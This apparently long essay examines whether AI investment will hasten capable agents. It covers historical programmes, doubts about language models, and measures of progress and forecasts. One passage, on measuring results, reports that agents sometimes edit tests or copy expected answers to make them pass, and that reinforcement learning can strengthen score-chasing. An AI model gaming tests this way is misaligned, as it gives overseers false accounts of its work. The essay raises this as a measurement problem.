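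In 1983 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Over ten years the agency spent about $1 billion on top of its normal computing budget. It planned the work as a pyramid, with chips at the bottom, then new kinds of computer, then software for vision, speech and reasoning, and three military applications at the top: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

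In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre along a road at walking pace. It later went faster, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the surface, and DARPA abandoned it before the end of the decade. Other parts of the programme did better, supporting important work on parallel computers and speech recognition. But by the early 1990s the agency had moved its money towards high-performance computing and no longer promised machine intelligence.

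Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on a failure to connect the parts. The applications needed vision and reasoning software that did not exist yet, and that software needed computers that were still being designed. Managers also changed often and disagreed about whether to push the basic technology or show early results. A more basic and harder problem was that expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied, worked in narrow fields, but adding thousands more rules did not make them generally intelligent.

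### Whether the comparison holds today

The most important difference is that today's funders can see what more money buys. With curves like those of Hoffmann and Khatri, a developer can estimate the result of a large training run before paying for all of it. In 1983, nobody had a curve showing how much closer to intelligence an expert system would get with another thousand rules. Investors now also see revenue after each step, whereas DARPA and the Japanese ministry had to commit to a decade of work in advance.

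This difference supports the claim about pace much more than the claim about sufficiency. A metric can improve smoothly without tracking the capability that matters. The Fifth Generation project reached its speed target but did not gain the capability that speed was supposed to deliver. Loss and time horizons are far better measures than logical steps per second, because people already pay for the systems that score well on them, but neither measures research taste.

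The historical analogy is also weaker than critics of AI spending sometimes suggest, because the earlier programmes lacked hardware as well as methods. A Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 cost roughly $15 million and performed at most about 1.9 billion operations a second. DARPA's whole $1 billion would have bought fewer than 70. Running together at full speed, they would have needed nearly 150,000 years to train Chinchilla, a job that now costs about $1 million. Neural networks were already an active field by 1986, but even funders who had picked the right idea could not have seen it work at scale. The failure of the two programmes therefore doesn't show how far money would have gone if only a method had been missing.

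Spending is also much higher now. Strategic Computing cost between $2 billion and $3 billion in today's money, about as much as the nine largest cloud companies now spend every day.

The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for the optimists. When the United States began large-scale work on the atomic bomb in 1942, physicists already had good reasons to think that a chain reaction would work, and they achieved one that December. The government spent about $2 billion in under four years. Because nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material, it built full-sized plants for several methods at once. The spending sped up the work because physicists already knew the principle, and what remained uncertain was which of a few methods would be quickest.

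### When money grows faster than the supply of people

In the 1960s the economist Frederic Scherer gave three reasons why faster development costs more. Teams start later steps before finishing earlier ones, so they have to redo some of the work. They pay for several approaches at once, most of which they will abandon. And each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. In a 1989 review of the research, Samuel Graves found that cutting development time by 1% usually raised the total cost by 1–2%.

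Those figures give a rough exchange rate. If the total cost of a project is proportional to *T*^−*e*, where *T* is its duration and *e* is between 1 and 2, then spending per year is proportional to *T*^−(*e*+1). Doubling the yearly budget therefore multiplies the duration by

2^(−1/(*e*+1)),

which is 0.71 if *e* is 1 and 0.79 if *e* is 2. A project that would have taken four years takes about three. The studies covered ordinary industrial products, though, whose budgets would otherwise have stayed level and whose designers knew roughly what they were building. AI budgets are already growing several-fold a year, so an extra doubling is worth less time, and for a method that nobody has invented yet the exchange rate is unknown.

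Extra money also raises pay. In 1998 Austan Goolsbee found that a significant part of any increase in government research spending went into higher salaries for American scientists and engineers, because the number of qualified people changes slowly. Ignoring this can make such spending look 30–50% more effective than it is. The bidding for AI researchers is an extreme case. If Meta pays $100 million to hire someone from OpenAI, Meta may gain a great deal, but the number of AI researchers in the world stays the same. The move brings capable agents closer only if the person does better work in the new job.

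Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and hired more researchers, who then applied for grants of their own. Applications kept growing after the budget stopped. The share that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006, and young scientists had particular trouble getting started. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in 2009 that a steadier increase would have used the money better.

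Unlike the NIH, AI companies spend most of their extra money on chips. Factories can increase chip production faster than universities can train researchers, and more computing makes each researcher more productive. AI systems may also make up for part of the shortage of researchers, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. The NIH's experience is more worrying as a guide to what follows a boom. AI developers are now hiring people and signing leases on the assumption that budgets will keep multiplying. Even if spending leveled off rather than fell, teams built for several times as much computing would have to compete for what was available, and some of the work begun during the boom would go unfinished.

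## If current models are not the path, does the investment still matter?

Most of this money supports large language models, and several prominent researchers doubt that such models will ever become fully capable agents. If they are right, the spending's effect on the arrival date depends on how much of what it buys, such as power connections and trained engineers, would also help a different method.

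### What the doubters think is missing

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, raises the broadest objection. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas intelligence means learning what will happen and using that to reach goals. An animal acts, sees what follows, and uses reward to learn whether the action was good. A language model in conversation gets no such signal, and its weights don't change when a user's reply is surprising. Patel objected that models can notice a mistake halfway through a problem and start again, but Sutton answered that the model itself does not change.

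Sutton also expects language models to repeat a pattern he described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make good use of more computation. Language models use a lot of computation, but they also depend on human writing, which is limited. Systems that produce their own data by acting don't have this limit.

Sutton has not softened his view much since. At Tsinghua University on 3 December 2026, he called today's systems "learned machines" rather than "learning machines", according to *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026). But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

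Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, left Meta in November 2025 to build world models. A world model predicts the state of the world after an action. A system plans by trying several sequences of actions inside the model and picking the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said such models must learn from video, sound and scientific data as well as text. In the same talk, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS".

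Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is more worried about how models learn. They pass very hard tests but fail at basic tasks, while people learn far more from far fewer examples. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* covers an interview in which he said that more computing and data no longer guarantee progress, so the field has returned to an age of research. But shortly after the interview, in November 2025, he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing.

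Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagrees with the industry mostly about timing. In October 2025 he said that agents would need about a decade to work like a human employee, because they could not remember what they were taught, use a computer reliably or handle enough kinds of input. He expected researchers to fix these problems one by one without abandoning language models.

### What the AAAI survey asked

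A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is usually cited as evidence that most researchers share these doubts. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said the question was about large language models, but its wording covers all current approaches.

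The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

The question also gave no date and covered only whether scaling would be enough. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect language models to succeed within five years with the help of one or two new ideas. The report appeared in March 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of under an hour. It is good evidence that academics did not then believe scaling alone would be enough, but we can infer little from it about when an Automated Coder will arrive.

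### How the objections fared in 2026

Agents' time horizon has grown from about two hours when Sutton spoke to Patel to about a working week, without agents changing their weights as they worked. Notes and error messages seem to be an adequate substitute for learning over a few days. They are probably much less adequate over a year, in which a human employee learns thousands of small lessons.

Reinforcement learning now gives models the goals and rewards that Sutton finds missing, at least in mathematics and programming. He told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof is more like computation than like learning how the physical world behaves. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the progress since 2024, as he would expect, but it built on models trained on human text, which he considers the wrong place to start. Khatri and colleagues also found that a stronger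 text-trained model gained more from reinforcement learning.

LeCun's objection hardly applies to software agents. A coding agent does not have to predict what a command will do, because it can run the command, look at the result and undo it, whereas a robot carrying a glass has to get it right the first time. The Automated Coder could therefore still arrive in 2027 even if LeCun is right about robots.

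Sutskever's complaint about uneven ability has held up best. In the tests of automated research described earlier, agents coped with the engineering but did poorly at the research itself. Yet Sutskever, who became SSI's chief executive in July 2025, has since signed a joint statement on slowing AI development. According to the statement, which Clark quotes, leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

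Within three months, Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents, he reported in January 2026.

The doubters' dates are also closer than their criticisms might suggest. Sutton gives a 10% chance that people will deeply understand intelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, according to *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026). In November 2025, Sutskever estimated five to twenty years. Many of the buildings and power plants now under construction will still be working then, though today's chips will not.

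### What could move to another method

Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues used two of them to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. Researchers later used newer generations of the chips to train LSTMs and then transformers. The chips are good at multiplying large grids of numbers, so they suit any method that mostly does this.

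Yann LeCun's alternative to current models still uses ordinary AI chips. His group at Meta used them to train V-JEPA 2, a world model released in 2025. The model is a transformer that learned from more than a million hours of video. After another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Nvidia is an investor in LeCun's company, AMI Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

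Sutton's approach fits today's chips less well. He and his student Kris De Asis work on streaming reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from each observation as it arrives and then discards it. A graphics chip is fast because it fetches a weight from memory once and uses it on hundreds of examples. With one example at a time, it would spend most of its time waiting for memory. De Asis says the method matched a standard algorithm on some tasks with about 1/140 of the computing, but Huang's account mentions only video games and simulated robots. De Asis also thinks more computing might help by letting agents run longer or save some experience for later training.

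*重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that in the longer run Sutton wants different hardware that processes data where it is stored instead of moving it back and forth. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, compared with about 700 for an H100 chip. If Oak Lab succeeded, a one-gigawatt data centre could power 50 million such minds, and its grid connection would keep its value even if every chip inside were scrapped.

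Learning from experience takes time that money cannot easily shorten. A company can buy a thousand robots, but each one still gathers experience in real time. Developers usually avoid this limit by using simulation, but Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a much smaller share of today's computing would help.

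People can move to a new approach more easily than chips can be repurposed for it. An engineer who can keep ten thousand chips running, or find out why a training run has failed, will be useful to anyone training a large network. LeCun and Sutskever came from the companies they now criticise.

Revenue is less dependable. If language models stopped improving, customers would presumably keep paying for the coding and office work that the models already do. But open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading models by Raschka's measure. They would soon catch up, and prices would fall. Anthropic and OpenAI would have less money for new research when they needed it most, and they would still owe their computing suppliers.

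Investors would also have to decide what to fund, and the doubters disagree about that. Sutton thinks it is very narrow to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He wants models that can answer questions such as whether accepting a job would make someone happy. He also admits that nobody can yet build OaK, the design he proposes.

AI research agents could help with the search for a new approach. In March 2026 Karpathy released a tool that lets a coding agent run experiments on a small language model without supervision, and the agent's changes cut the training time by about 11%. That kind of help would be very valuable to a small company that already has an unusual idea, but agents may be less useful for finding one. In Epoch AI's test, models did badly at finding a better training method within the existing approach, so they would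 probably do worse at replacing the approach altogether.

### Finding a method and scaling it up

Past breakthroughs needed little computing. Google's researchers trained the largest version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10^19 operations. GPT-4 needed roughly a million times as much. If computing grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. The industry achieved that increase in about five, because early budgets were small and could grow much faster than fourfold a year.

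If researchers found a new method in 2027, AI companies would already have the hardware to train models with it at large scale. At 30% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would take about eleven hours to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required. In practice, no company could put all its chips on one job, and engineers would need months or years to make an unfamiliar method work at that scale.

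Today's spending probably won't make the discovery of a new method come much sooner, but will greatly shorten the time from that discovery to capable agents. It will save less time the later the discovery comes, because the chips of 2026 will have worn out by 2035, though the chip factories, buildings and power supply will remain.

Some discoveries may also need large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a researcher with only a few chips could easily miss a similar invention.

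### How the money could get in the way

The same spending could also keep researchers away from better ideas. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Backpropagation, the main way of training neural networks, became well known in 1986, but neural networks did not take over until about 25 years later, when graphics chips made them fast enough. The transformer probably benefited from the available hardware too, because it can process all the tokens of a text at once during training, unlike an LSTM.

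The designs that lost out are harder to identify. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described one example, capsule networks, a rival design for recognising images. They needed unusual operations, which ran slowly because chips and software had been tuned for the standard ones. When an idea takes weeks to test instead of hours, most researchers will work on something else, so nobody learns whether it was any good.

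More specialised chips would make this worse. In 2024 the startup Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. Most AI chips are still much more flexible, but a company that has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth has a strong reason to prefer methods that run well on them.

The effect on people may be stronger. Sutton told Patel that researchers "get locked into" approaches based on human knowledge, though he admitted he was speculating about the psychology. AAAI's report describes a field that depends more and more on graphics chips, with researchers moving to companies because the hardware is there. LeCun had twelve years of research and a large staff at Meta. Abdullahi reports in *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* that he left when the company concentrated on language models.

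Yet the boom has also paid for the dissenters.

| Company | Approach | Raised since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | Undisclosed, with a focus on better generalisation | $3 billion |
| World Labs | Models of three-dimensional space | About $1.2 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion |
| Oak Lab | Agents that learn continually from experience | Still raising money in July 2026 |

These companies have raised a little over $5 billion, about as much as the nine largest cloud companies spend on capital assets in two days. Live Science puts venture capital for generative AI at $56 billion in 2024 alone. The list of companies is incomplete, and it leaves out unusual research inside the big companies, which do not publish what they spend on it. If OpenAI gave a tenth of its research computing to such work, that would be around $2 billion a year.

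The alternatives' share of the money is therefore tiny, but the sums are large by earlier standards. AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised its billion, which The Next Web (2026) calls Europe's largest seed round ever. Investors would hardly have paid that much for a research plan without the boom. For now, the extra money probably helps the alternatives more than the lock-in hurts them, although the boom has also raised the pay of the researchers they compete for.

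A crash in AI investment would be worse for labs pursuing other approaches. When expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, funding fell across the field, and many machine learning researchers later avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to AAAI's report. Sutton, speaking to Sequoia Capital, described even 2003 as an AI winter. Neural network research survived partly because it was cheap. SSI and AMI Labs could operate on their cash reserves for some years, but a company in Oak Lab's position might never get started.

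If AI investment crashed, the surviving companies could at least buy computing cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, other companies bought unused fibre-optic cable for very little and used it for decades. AI chips wear out much sooner, so the cheap computing would not last long.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that language models and their direct successors have a 60% chance of producing a fully capable agent within ten years, and that all other approaches together have an independent 15% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

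1 − (0.40 × 0.85) = 0.66

or 66%. All of these numbers are invented, as are the ones below.

Suppose the current approach fails and investors move their money to the others. The other approaches' 15% chance over ten years is equivalent to a steady rate of about 1.6% a year, and suppose the new money triples that rate. If investors give up on language models after three years, the ten-year chance rises to 32%. If they give up after eight years, it rises only to 20%. If they instead abandon AI altogether, it might fall to 5%.

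The chance that at least one approach succeeds is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the current approach succeeds and *q* is the chance that another succeeds if the current one fails.

| Chance for the current approach | Capital stays put (15%) | Moves after 3 years (32%) | Moves after 8 years (20%) | Funding collapses (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 73% | 68% | 62% |
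| 20% | 32% | 46% | 36% | 24% |
| 0% | 15% | 32% | 20% | 5% |

Whether the investment can be redirected matters most to people who think it is going to the wrong place. The argument about moving capital raises the overall probability that capable agents arrive from 5% to 32% for someone who gives the current approach no chance, but by only 11 percentage points for someone who gives it a 60% chance.

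Even if language models are not the path to capable agents, they would probably keep improving a little each year and earning money rather than fail suddenly, so investors might take most of the decade to change their minds. 80,000 Hours expects AI to use a very large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by about 2032. If investors began to doubt language models only then, they could still move money to other methods, but total investment would no longer be growing rapidly.

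The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would hurt every approach. If language models failed because general intelligence is harder than expected, the other approaches would probably fail too, so the 15% should be lower in that case. But it should be higher if language models become useful research agents, because even models that fall short of general intelligence might help people develop another approach.

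### Cases that fit neither side

The calculation treats the current approach and its rivals as separate, but the most likely successors may combine them. According to 80,000 Hours, developers have already changed what they scale each time returns began to fall, moving from pre-training to human feedback and then to reasoning. Each step could have counted as a new approach, but they all still built on the language model.

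Letting a language model keep learning while it works would address Sutton's main complaint without following his advice. Patel's interview with Sutskever suggests that SSI has a similar idea in mind, a model that learns from deployment. Nearly all of today's investment would carry over, but such a model could be expensive to serve. Millions of customers now share one set of weights. A trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, so giving a million customers their own copies would fill the memory of 12.5 million H100s. If each customer's learning changed only an add-on a hundredth of that size, the add-ons would fit on about 125,000 H100s. Memory is already the scarcest component, and a breakthrough in continual learning would make it scarcer.

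Hybrid systems are just as hard to classify. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved olympiad problems in 2024, combines a language model with the kind of reinforcement learning used to master chess and Go. *强化学习之父* (金, 2026) reports that Sutton cites AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience. A supporter of language models could cite it too, because the system started from one.

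Investment in language models could still matter if today's models discover the design that replaces them. Suppose that in 2029 a team of AI agents finds a method with no attention mechanism, no pre-training on text and no weights from any earlier model. Sutton would have been right that language models were not the final design. But the agents that found the method, the chips used to test it and the revenue that paid for the search would all have come from investment in language models. Without that money, the discovery might have taken another decade.

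## Should progress be judged by results or by descent from current models?

Results should decide whether capable agents have arrived, while a system's descent from current models is mainly useful for predicting when they will. Suppose a forecaster says that capable agents will arrive by 2030, and in 2029 they do, but from a design with no attention mechanism and no pre-training on text. People will disagree about whether the forecast was right, because the agents did not develop from the language models the forecaster was watching. Part of the confusion is between what counts as arrival and what evidence best predicts it.

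### What should count as arrival

Imagine that a hospital needs a new appointment system, which would take a skilled programmer about a month to build, and tries two AI systems on the job. The first is fairly small and has an unfamiliar design. It asks two questions about the hospital's rules, works for three days and delivers a program that passes every test, including ones it had never seen. The second is a language model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as any model of 2026. It writes most of the program but contradicts one of its own early decisions, and engineers have to step in eleven times.

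Only the unfamiliar design has behaved as a capable agent, because it did long work with little help. Most of the reasons for caring about the arrival date also depend on what work a system can do. The hospital needs fewer programmers whether or not the system uses a transformer, and an AI company that owned such a system could speed up its research. The AI Futures Project's milestones are also based on results. For example, an Automated Coder is any AI, whatever its design, that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers.

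Judging by results requires more than one success, because a single success might be luck or the work of a narrow specialist. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. A system with an even chance of finishing such a project would finish at least 40 out of 50 independent projects less than once in 80,000 attempts. If the 50 projects are also of many kinds, a specialist will fail most of them. Knowing the system's ancestry would not help much to rule out a specialist, since a language model can be one too.

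A test of results still needs limits on human help and cost, and a standard for reliability. If the unfamiliar design used $1 million of electricity on the hospital's program, it would be remarkable but too expensive to use.

An investor in a company that makes only language models has good reason to ask whether language models in particular will become capable agents, and so does a researcher who shares LeCun's doubts. But that is a different forecast from whether AI of any kind will do so. Hybrids such as AlphaProof also make it hard to judge, because someone has to decide how much of a system must come from a language model before it counts as one.

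### Why descent still helps with prediction

Extending a trend works when whatever produced it continues. The next leading model will probably come from the same companies as the last one, with a somewhat better base model and more reinforcement learning, so the recent doubling time is a reasonable guide to its horizon. The hospital's unfamiliar system has no such record, and seven years of data on language models are of very little use in predicting how fast it will improve. Its horizon could grow from a month to a year within weeks once its makers used more chips, or it could stay where it was.

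Measured progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which shows how much a change of method can matter. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 on its Capabilities Index, where growth sped up by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, where it sped up by 40%. Someone who extended the index's old trend would have underestimated the next two years, which brought nearly four years of progress at the old rate. There was no sign of the speedup in the earlier scores, but knowing that developers were about to scale up a different kind of training would have helped to predict it.

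Comparing models by descent also helps to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace. Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year on its version of the index. Mythos Preview, from a new and larger family of models, scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, from the old family, was only about one point above it, which is within the usual scatter. Tracking only the best score would therefore have shown a sharp acceleration, even though there was almost none within the Opus family.

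dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways, for example with only the Opus models or only the public ones. dprkay thinks the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, compared with METR's main estimate of 1.9. The difference matters most for distant milestones, which a steeper line brings forward much more than a single jump does.

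But forecasters can give descent too much weight. METR's long-run trend starts with GPT-2, which could not use tools, and runs through chatbots and reasoning models. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years even as the methods changed, presumably because money, chips and researchers kept increasing and somebody found a new method whenever an old one began to yield less. A forecaster who discarded the trend at every change of method would have done badly. The old trend would still be somewhat useful for forecasting an unfamiliar design if it came from one of the leading companies and ran on ordinary AI chips. It would be less useful for a design that needed entirely new hardware.

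### How measures of results can mislead

If results are to settle the matter, somebody has to measure them, and each available measure has its own faults.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of well-specified tasks that an agent can finish | Few tasks are long enough, and real work is messier |
| Uplift | How much faster people work with AI | People misjudge their own speed |
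| Revenue | What customers will pay for | Prices and market share also change it |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance across many benchmarks | It depends on which benchmarks go in, and few are hard enough |
| Finished real work | Whether the result is of use to anybody | It is slow to judge, mostly private, and people usually helped |

Every fixed test saturates. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Scores have almost stopped rising because there is so little room left to improve, and companies no longer report them.

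The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this by joining many tests into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, which examiners developed for comparing people who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, the expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model can get a rating without taking every test.

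The formula also shows why the index needs a constant supply of harder tests. With *s* = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 4 units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 5 units above scores 99.3%. A few mislabelled questions could hide a difference that small, so easy benchmarks are almost useless for comparing the best models, and their ratings depend on a few hard ones. The choice of those hard benchmarks therefore matters a great deal, and developers can tune their models for them. As noted earlier, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests.

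Cheating is a newer problem. An agent that has to make tests pass can sometimes edit the tests or copy the expected answers. Heavy reinforcement learning can make this more likely. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in the rewards of even one can strengthen a model's tendency to chase scores.

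Even modest cheating can distort a time horizon. Suppose an agent honestly completes 40% of tasks that take people 40 hours, and passes another 10% by cheating. An evaluator who misses the cheating will record a 50% success rate and a horizon of 40 hours. If only the honest completions count, the horizon is about 27 hours on METR's curve with *b* = 1. Two models with the same measured horizon could therefore differ considerably in ability.

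Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of AI forecasts, have called attempts to predict future AI from METR's time-horizon graph misguided. One difficulty is that longer tasks tend to need more specialised knowledge as well as more time. A model can gain a longer horizon by knowing more about graphics chips, for example, without getting better at keeping a long project on track. The horizon therefore reflects a mixture of skills and is a less pure measure of persistence than its name implies, but it is still informative because real projects need the same mixture.

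The gap between benchmarks and companies' own work is a bigger worry. Naam's comparison, discussed earlier, put the benchmark horizon at 33 times the one OpenAI found on its staff's work. If that ratio held and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon on OpenAI's real work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks. The gap has been widening, so the delay could be longer.

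Uplift is closer to what matters for research, but people are poor judges of it. In METR's first trial, in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's next results, in February 2026, showed a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 times on average. An eight-hour job would take two hours at the staff's figure and about seven at METR's.

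Part of the difference may be real. Anthropic's programmers have better access to AI than most people, and they answered later. METR also thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. Still, after the 2025 result, a self-reported 4 is weak evidence of a true 4. The true figure will also become harder to measure as fewer programmers agree to work without AI.

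Customers' payments are harder to game, since most businesses will not keep paying for a tool that does nothing for them. But a company's revenue also rises when it takes customers from a rival, and its growth can't be extrapolated far. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Another 300-fold rise would take it to $9 trillion in 2029, and one more to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times what the world now produces in a year. The growth must slow at some point, but the past figures don't show when.

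Finished real work is the most convincing evidence of progress, but it is also the hardest to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index as outputs. Lines of code are a poor measure of finished work because agents can write more code than a job needs. The number of experiments can also rise just because each one is smaller. A better measure would be the share of projects given to agents alone that the requester accepts. It would have to include failures, which companies seldom announce.

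### Three measures and one date

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project turned three of these measures into dates for the Automated Coder. Until then, the group had relied on the time horizon. They guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, worked out how much effective compute would produce it, and estimated when a company would have that much. The group now says that nobody knows which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will keep growing exponentially or grow faster, which can move the date by years.

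The group prefers uplift, and its simple version of the method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus one, the part that AI contributes, and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift that an Automated Coder would give and *T* the doubling time, the wait is

*T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

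Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The starting figure of 2 is a compromise between METR's trials and the Anthropic survey. Changing it, while keeping the other two numbers, has this effect:

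| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's estimate | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's estimate | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff | 13 months | September 2027 |

The dispute over uplift therefore changes the forecast by about two and a half years. The doubling time matters at least as much and rests on weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos had come out ahead of Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress felt slower. Using three and a half months instead of five shortens the wait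 from 21 months to 15. If staff exaggerate by the same factor every time, the trend is still somewhat informative, but if their enthusiasm has grown as the models improved, the true doubling time is longer.

The leading company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The revenue method combines this relationship with the forecasters' guess of how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Suppose, for illustration, that they guessed $500 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow a little over sevenfold, which corresponds to 13 points. At the group's estimate of 15 points a year, this would take between ten and eleven months. The forecasters expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, more slowly than the past relationship implies, which would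 stretch the wait to between 12 and 15 months.

Predicting revenue from AI capability is better than extrapolating the revenue trend, because a forecast based on capability will change if AI progress slows. But this method ignores other causes of revenue changes, such as profit margins and how much computing a company sets aside for customers.

Each forecaster weighted the three methods, with uplift weighted most heavily, and then adjusted the result by judgement. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's range was wide, mainly to allow for errors in the model and shortages of training data, with a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of no arrival before late 2070.

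Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the three methods agreed. The agreement deserves less weight than if three people had reached it independently, because one person supplied the guesses for all three methods, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views. All the forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues said that even the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would probably come in 2027. An Automated Coder should arrive no later than that, so Lifland's median must have moved at least two years earlier in the space of three months, which shows how uncertain the August methods left the date.

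An Automated Coder of any design would count under all three measures. The extrapolations, however, depend on the kind of system, because they assume that the process behind today's models will continue.

### Training compute and model generations

Other measures are based on what goes into a model or what type of model it is. Training compute is the oldest of these, and several laws use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $190 million.

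In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. According to 机器之心, these included models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any run above 10^26 operations, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research. Because most research computing goes into work other than the final run, as described earlier, the size of that run is a poor guide to how capable the model is.

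Caputo (2025) warned early that year, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that laws based on the scale of pre-training could become less effective as companies turned to reasoning. Relatedly, Epoch AI notes that distillation and synthetic training data can use a lot of compute and make a model more capable, yet the usual measures of training compute often leave them out. In the hospital example, a rule based on compute would cover the giant language model that failed but not the small system that succeeded.

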